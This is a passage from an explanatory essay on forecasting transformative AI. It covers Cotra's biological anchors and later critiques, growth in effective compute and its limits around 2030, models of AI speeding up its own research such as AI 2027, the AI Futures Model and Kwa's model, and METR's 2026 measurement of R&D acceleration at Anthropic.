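| Neural network, short horizon | *H* from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 65% for all three horizons |
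| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | *H* from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | |
| Neural network, long horizon | *H* from 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The evolution figure comes from multiplying 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of evolution by 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at a time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second). A human brain performs only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP during childhood and youth, and Cotra raised this figure by about a factor of a thousand. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

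She also ruled out requirements below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and discounted those up to 10<sup>27</sup>. If so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

The remaining inputs, listed in Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, are used to estimate when someone could pay for the computation required. Better algorithms would halve that requirement every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. Together, these inputs gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031,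 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. The implied chance of it arriving in any given year, if it had not already arrived, was just under 3% between 2030 and 2050 and below 2% for the rest of the century.

Cotra's own forecast moved earlier within two years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median around 2040. She changed her forecast because AI had progressed surprisingly fast, she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, and she had come to think that training on short-horizon tasks might be enough to produce such a system.

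### Which inputs were wrong

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He used John Crox's 2025 report card on a later model, which Tom Davidson built in 2023 by extending Cotra's to include AI's help with AI research. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Their big error was on algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when the measured figure was about 200%. Together, their inputs implied that AI companies' effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured figure was 10.7-fold.

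That difference alone moves the forecast by about ten years. Alexander puts the gap between 2020's AI and the anchors at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take almost 22 years to cross at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in the lower rate. When Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's model, the resulting date for AGI was 2030.

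Cotra had said that she'd spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on one study, which found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score, and progress towards a transformative model might be harder. That adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it explains less than a third of the error. Most of the error came from the study's figure, since even 70% is far below 200%. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet was an easy target by then and researchers had already made the obvious savings, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve.

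Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had spotted a related fault in 2022. Cotra gave single values to inputs such as algorithmic progress, so her final distribution was too narrow. It put the probability of transformative AI arriving by today's typical median forecast date at less than 10%. Letting algorithmic progress range from 30% to 200% would have shown how much the result depended on it.

Correct inputs to Cotra's model would not have persuaded everyone. Experienced forecasters predicted several of those inputs in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their numbers, but their own median forecast was 3.75%. Evidently they doubted the method as well as the numbers, or believed something else would prevent or delay transformative AI.

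### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method. In a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*, he argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to how much an AI will need. Moravec had made the same comparison and predicted a date that proved wrong. Yudkowsky also expected new paradigms, which a smooth rate of algorithmic progress can't represent. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki copy of Alexander's 2022 discussion, adds that he thought AI would come sooner than Cotra's model implied.

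Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra's report did not make. Cotra had estimated when it would become affordable to train transformative AI in one giant run. She had used that estimate as a guide to when transformative AI would arrive, without claiming that it would arrive by that route.

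Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but it is less clear that the anchors caused it. Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors cancel out. This doesn't reassure critics, who argue that if a procedure yields a number that depends on counting worms, its more sober numbers deserve suspicion too. In a comment that Alexander reposted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph identified a more specific weakness. Cotra had judged how far AI lagged behind the brain partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they don't measure the algorithms of 2020, but the model counts algorithmic progress from that year.

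Alexander thinks Cotra has been closer to right about paradigms so far, since computation and steady improvement explain most of what has happened since 2020. He treats the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as a small departure from the trend. This may understate their importance, because a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that on some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind all modern language models.

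### Effective compute

Whatever one thinks of the anchors, forecasters still use the other half of Cotra's method. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better software, so the two yearly growth factors multiply as well:

$$g_{\text{effective}} = g_{\text{compute}} \times g_{\text{software}}$$

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which together imply a similar 5.2-fold annual growth in compute.

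Software progress is much harder to measure. The long-standing estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, is that the computation required for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who helped produce that estimate, gave a new best guess of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60 for recent models. But that figure measures the fall in computation needed to match an existing ability, and developers who do this can often train on the output of a stronger model, which a company at the frontier doesn't have.

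A worked example shows what these numbers do to a date. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so five years of software progress must be added first. At 3-fold a year that is a factor of 243, which makes Grok 4 equivalent to 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>, about 250,000 times more. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the wait is

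$$\frac{\log_{10}(250{,}000)}{\log_{10}(15)} \approx 4.6 \text{ years}$$

which ends in early 2030. The same calculation with other rates gives:

| Software gain per year | Effective compute per year | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Medium-horizon anchor reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's rate) | 6.5× | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | mid-2034 |
| 2× | 10× | 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | late 2031 |
| 3× | 15× | 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | early 2030 |
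| 10× | 50× | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> | early 2027 |
| 50× | 250× | 1.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> | before July 2025 |

The prediction in the bottom row has already failed, so either software progress is slower than 50-fold a year or the anchor is too low. At 10-fold a year, the short-horizon prediction has failed too, because companies would have passed that anchor in 2025. The choice of anchor still matters to anyone planning for three years, because at 15-fold growth, moving from the medium horizon to the short or the long one shifts the date by about two years. That shift is decisive in a forecast for 2030, though it would be trivial in one for the 2050s.

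Ho's central guess is also less solid than it looks, because software gains may depend on computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues broke down an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature accounted for less than another factor of 10. Much of the rest appeared only as models got bigger. In one comparison, the Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and Ho is wary of extrapolating from them by a factor of 100,000 to the size of real models. He also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress. But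 if Gundlach and colleagues are right, slower growth in computation would slow software progress as well.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Cotra's method treats training compute as a single quantity that raises ability at a steady rate. This was fair until about 2024, because most compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since then companies have shifted towards reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let finished models think for longer on each question. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be worse.

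One can still fit these gains into the method by counting them as software progress, as Ho's guess of 10-fold a year does. But that assumes they will keep coming at the same rate, which Toby Ord disputes because of how much computation reinforcement learning needs. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning therefore yields between a thousand and a million times less information for the same computation. Scaling it up added little to total training computation at first because companies started with so little of it. Once reinforcement learning takes as much computation as pre-training, a further tenfold increase in it multiplies the total more than fivefold.

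Thinking time has a different drawback, which is that a company pays for it every time somebody asks a question, whereas it pays for training only once, however many people use the model. Having a model think long enough to do a task can cost more than hiring a person to do it. If Ord is right, part of the jump in ability since 2024 was a one-off, and further progress will again depend on how much computation companies can afford.

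Capability scores do not yet show the gains from reasoning models running out. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Two years of steady gains are hard to reconcile with a quick, one-off jump. They are consistent with a slower version of Ord's argument, in which companies have sustained this pace by spending more and more. If so, the limits on spending matter even more.

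### What happens around 2030

AI companies cannot keep multiplying their computing power by four or five every year. Many forecasters therefore conclude that the next few years are unusually important. They expect AI progress to slow along with the growth in computing power, unless AI first becomes able to do research or to pay for a vast expansion. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that the slowdown would begin about four years after its publication.

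Slower growth in effective compute lowers the hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened already. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the effective compute required is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten factors of ten. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, companies cover about 1.2 of those factors annually, so the chance of arrival is 12% in 2027 and 47% by the end of 2030. The hazard in 2030 is 18%. If growth then drops to 3-fold, companies cover less than half a factor a year, and the hazard in 2031 is 9%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the hazard halves entirely because growth slows, with no change in the forecaster's view of how hard the problem is.

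Whether growth will really slow depends on several limits, and the 2026 data say different things about each.

Money is the tightest constraint on growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies' spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, or 3% of US GDP, and it takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that pay for it. For computation to keep growing 4-fold a year, this spending would eventually have to more than double annually. Even if it only doubled each year, starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's current output. The economy could sustain that only if AI were already making it grow much faster.

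The supply of chips allows the leading AI companies a few more years of rapid growth in computing power. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. The leading companies can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, since OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computation every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow no faster than the chip industry. Supply is already tight, since the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026.

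Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Rather than train for more than about nine months, a company does better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would then face the same limits on money and supply.

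Electric power has so far held companies back less than many people feared. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and the company has forecast a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that number is 12, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, compared with 3-fold a year over the previous two years. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so most of those that will matter in 2028 are already planned or under construction. The largest today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, capacity at the largest single site grows a little over 2-fold a year, though a company can spread one training run across several sites.

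The data limit has changed most. The stock of human writing is finite, but companies now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and they keep the models' correct solutions as new training data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Training on checkable problems works best in mathematics and programming. Good data remains scarce for work that a program can't check, so this limit may make AI's abilities uneven without slowing overall progress.

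Together, the 2026 figures suggest slower growth in the leading companies' computation from some time between 2028 and 2031, but not a sudden stop. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and each new generation of chips is better value. The hazard rate would then fall gradually.

The limit on spending could also rise. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a much faster rate than its tenfold growth in 2025. Investors who see revenue like that will pay for more chips, so the more useful AI is, the later the slowdown will come. Software progress could offset slower growth in computing power, especially if AI does more of the research, unless the gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. A forecaster who expects software to keep improving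 anyway should lower the hazard after 2030 only a little.

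## Modelling AI that speeds up its own development

Forecasts from trend lines and computing power mostly take the pace of AI research as given. But AI systems now do a growing share of that research, so better AI can speed up the development of its successors. Two things limit this feedback. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas, however many they have. If the feedback is stronger than these limits, progress could speed up so much that transformative AI arrives years before the dates forecast from trend lines.

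### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published two papers on this feedback. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain it with a toy example. A company has a fixed stock of chips, enough to run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

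| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Time taken | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling of the AI's efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress fades. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many, ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Taken literally, the model then implies that the AI becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. The tipping point is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

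Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, express the same idea as an equation:

$$\dot S = a\,\left(L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

*S* is the level of AI software. It doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI's abilities improve by an equally useful amount. $\dot S$ is the rate at which *S* grows, *L* is research labour, *C* is the computing power for experiments, and *a* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with computing power. λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

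Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to *S*. Holding *C* constant and dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \text{constant} \times S^{\lambda\alpha - \beta}$$

Each doubling of the software level takes $2^{\beta-\lambda\alpha}$ times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if the ratio $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

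Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, because *r* is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Epoch AI estimated it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Davidson and Houlden doubled this because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger computers, each with its own easy discoveries. Finally, they lowered it to a median of 1.2 to account for returns getting worse by 2030. Most of these adjustments are rough judgements, so Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is more informative than the median. The range implies about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

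Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.3 for λα and 0.25 for β, so each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. The initial jump in the pace of progress matters more over the first year. They consider AI that could replace every human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and estimate that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. At the median, a year would bring eight years of software progress even if the pace then stayed constant. Since software accounts for about half of recent AI progress, that equals four years of overall progress. Their simulations give about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

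Progress can be fast even in a feedback loop that eventually fades. Eth and Davidson calculate that with *r* at 0.7 and the first doubling taking one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that AI could pass the tipping point before any acceleration is visible. The current speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether the loop can sustain itself.

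### How strong the loop is now

Davidson and Houlden's model begins when AI has already taken over AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that also applies while people still do part of the work. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. In simplified notation, this happens if

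$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times u \times k > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. *u* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *k* is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the first term is 1. They estimate that *k* is about 6.5. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

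Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is equivalent to a compound gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain should be below 9%.

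This is only weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold. The 9% is an average, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the benefit per point would have reached the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to about 7% with Anson Ho's newer guess that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, in place of the older threefold estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

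An acceleration could also stall. Suppose two processes each take half of the computation needed to train an AI, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they eliminated that process's computation entirely, training would still need half as much computation as before, and they could reduce it no further. AI may also get much better at problems with checkable answers, including many in algorithm design, without improving as much at other work. AI research would then speed up well before the economy did.

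The most disputed limit is computing power for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, extra labour can partly make up for scarce chips. With α at 0.5, a hundred times as much labour has the same effect as ten times as much of both labour and computing power. But if every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power, more researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use. Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to find out which is closer to the truth, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

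Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation that each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. The reply is weaker if the most useful experiments must be nearly as large as the best current models, because those experiments get bigger as AI advances.

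### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

To put a date on this, a forecaster has to model the years before AI can do the research. The AI 2027 team tried to model the whole path. Their timelines model, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. In some simulations the doubling time stayed constant, while in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. A simulation ended when the horizon reached the length required for a superhuman coder, which Jurkovic put at six weeks and Lifland at ten years. The model then brought the date forward to allow for AI's growing help with research. A second version, which they preferred, stopped extrapolating earlier and added estimates of the time needed to get from doing well on benchmarks to doing the real job.

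A separate takeoff forecast covered what would follow a superhuman coder. AI 2027 predicted that research would go only five times as fast at first, even with code written 100 times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run. People working without AI would need a median of 19 years to get from a Superhuman AI Researcher to one vastly better than any human, and a median of 95 more to reach superintelligence. The forecast put the two steps at about nine months in total, because AI would make research 25 times as fast at the start and 2,000 times as fast by the end. These estimates were very uncertain, with an 80% interval for the 95-year step of 2.4 years to a million years.

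In 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the timelines model's code and published a long critique. He mainly criticised the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, such a curve reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2029, even if AI can initially do only tasks that take a nanosecond. The model's dates therefore depended heavily on the 10% figure, but the original version fixed it at a single value with little justification.

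He also applied the model's formula for AI assistance to past years. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was more than 50% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself thought AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. In the second version, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves, not the curve that the published write-up fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks.

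titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. The fits were almost equally good, but one curve reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months. He concluded that the data could not choose between such models, and that people should make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid him $500 for the mistakes he had found and agreed to fix most of them. They still said superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they said the critique would not move their median much, but they later edited the reply to say it might. Lifland gave the 10% figure a range of uncertainty. The two also called their forecast the best available and challenged others to do better.

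The lack of a better model would not make this one's output reliable. titotal showed that the model added little evidence to the judgements built into it, but did not show that those judgements were wrong. A plan meant to hold up under uncertainty still needs rough odds, if only to decide how much to spend on preparing for an early arrival.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replaced both the timelines model and the takeoff forecast with the AI Futures Model. Its main inputs are METR's trend and projections of the leading company's computing power and research staff. The model estimates how much AI automates and speeds up software research over time, and uses this to date the milestones. It runs many simulations with different parameter values, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes many of those values as intuitive guesses.

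The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder. It projects the time horizon forward until the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. Unlike METR's extrapolation, the model ties the horizon to effective compute, so the horizon grows more slowly when a company adds chips or staff more slowly, and faster when AI helps with the research. Later doublings of the horizon can also be easier or harder than earlier ones.

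In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when it automates coding, how quickly its taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the benefit of faster coding.

The third stage starts when people no longer contribute to the research. Faster coding then helps less and less, because experiments use all the computing power. Better research taste still helps, because it gets more out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs happen when taste alone improves quickly enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. With Lifland's median values, each doubling would take 20% longer, but the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. Growth in computing power also helps, so outcomes range from superintelligence within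 months to progress that stalls until the company gets more chips.

With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and possible shortages of data. Kokotajlo's parameters gave 2029, and he moved his forecast to 2030. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. These forecasts are from December 2025, and the team moved its dates earlier during 2026.

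The new model gave much later dates than the old one. With median parameters, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The team attributed the five years to four changes:

| Change in the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for growth in the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
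| Counting computing power for experiments as an input | 1 year |

The two-year delay came partly from a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the equation above, the growth rate also depends on $S^{-\beta}$, which falls as software improves, so a one-off boost to research wears off unless research effort keeps growing. The old model also overestimated how much AI would help develop a superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. titotal had criticised this part too, but he focused more on the shape of the curve. Most of the five years came from better modelling of AI research, and very little from new evidence about AI.

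### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was too complicated and too sensitive to the time horizon. In February 2026 he published an alternative with eight parameters, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its central equation resembles Davidson and Houlden's:

$$\dot S = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

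*L* is now human labour only, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour when half of the tasks are automated, and a hundred times as much when 99% are. The model never reaches full automation, so human labour is always a limit.

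The automated fraction follows an S-shaped curve:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v \ln(CS/E)}}$$

*CS* is effective compute, *E* is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Kwa assumed that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes about 4.5 times as much effective compute if 1/*v* is 1.5, and about 67 times as much if it is 4.2.

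A rough calculation shows where Kwa's date comes from. It starts at 37.5% automation, the middle of his range, and assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With 1/*v* at 2.85, also the middle of its range, AI reaches 99% automation in late 2031. Changing only 1/*v* gives dates from the end of 2028 to mid-2034. Kwa's full model gives a later median, 2032, because it also slows the growth of computing power after 2029 and makes software improvements harder to find.

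Kwa made several assumptions that push the date later. He leaves out faster-than-exponential growth in time horizon, and he doesn't model superhuman research taste. Even so, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of his simulations. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

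That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Kwa took his parameter values from other timeline models and from asking around, so the agreement between his dates and the AI Futures Model's is not independent confirmation. He also thinks that testing the model on past data is probably infeasible, because AI did little of the research before 2025. The agreement does show that the dates don't depend on the AI Futures Model's more elaborate machinery. Someone who accepts similar estimates of software progress and automation will get a date in the early 2030s from either model.

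### One parameter, two decades

Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model concerns the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. He found that changing it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The effect is so large because it compounds. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of eight work years and the current horizon is 4 hours, which leaves 12 doublings. If the first takes four months, the total depends on what happens to the others:

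| Time for each doubling compared with the last | Total for 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less | 2.4 years |
| The same | 4 years |
| 10% more | 7.1 years |

Several curves fit METR's data equally well, so the data can't show which row is right. When Kokotajlo made every doubling equally hard and left his other parameters unchanged, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years brought it back to 2030. He noted that the required time horizon might also have to change, because a horizon of a given length means something different if later doublings don't get easier. A forecaster who varies one parameter at a time can therefore misjudge the overall uncertainty.

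### When detail helps

Some questions need a detailed model. Kwa's model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it can't estimate how long AI would take to go from automating code to superintelligence. The AI Futures Model can estimate this, although the result depends on poorly known facts about research taste. A detailed model also makes it easier to find mistaken assumptions. The old model ignored diminishing returns without its developers realising it, and critics can find such a mistake only if somebody has written the mechanism down, which a trend line doesn't do.

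When forecasting a single date, adding parameters to a model helps only if somebody can measure them. METR's original trend was based on 11 AI models, too few to determine the shape of a curve with many adjustable parameters. A simple model makes it easier to see which guess determines the date. Adding parameters can make a guess look like a calculation, and it makes bugs harder to find. In the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland's own median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because he expected unknown errors. He later said he was glad he had made that adjustment.

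Kwa and Kokotajlo agree that more good studies of how much AI speeds up programmers would improve both kinds of model. If there were enough of them to show a trend, Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate that speedup than the length of the tasks AI can do. Kwa's model already starts from an estimate of the speedup, and repeated studies would show how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

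## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Any model of AI speeding up its own development has to start with an estimate of how much AI helps now. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence about this, and the available measures disagreed widely. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, the company merged 8 times as much code per person as it used to, and its models improved about twice as fast as before. Some of this disagreement is error, and the rest arises because a person's speed at a task, the volume of code and the pace of progress are different quantities. A large rise in one can produce a much smaller rise in another.

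### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The passages Zvi quotes list what Anthropic gave them, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

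The main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

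METR's overall judgement is less precise and also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the team think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. If progress is twice as fast as it was, then without AI it would still be 1.2 times as fast, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

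METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant limits in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in this conclusion.

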